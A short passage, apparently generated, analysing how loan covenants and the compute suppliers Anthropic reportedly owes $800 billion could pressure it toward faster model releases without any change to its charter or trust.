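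Lenders could impose conditions without a vote. A loan agreement might require Anthropic to keep a minimum amount of cash or limit its spending, and treat a breach as a default. Delaying a model for safety reasons could then put the company in breach. The trust's directors would have approved the loan, presumably when the limits looked easy to meet.

The companies to which Anthropic owes the $800 billion may have more leverage than any lender. If Anthropic could not pay on time, it would have to ask them to postpone or reduce its commitments. Amazon and Google, which hold Class N stock, also sell computing. In return for agreeing, a supplier could ask for earlier access to models, exclusive rights to sell them or a faster release schedule. Anthropic could grant all of these without amending its charter or changing the trust.
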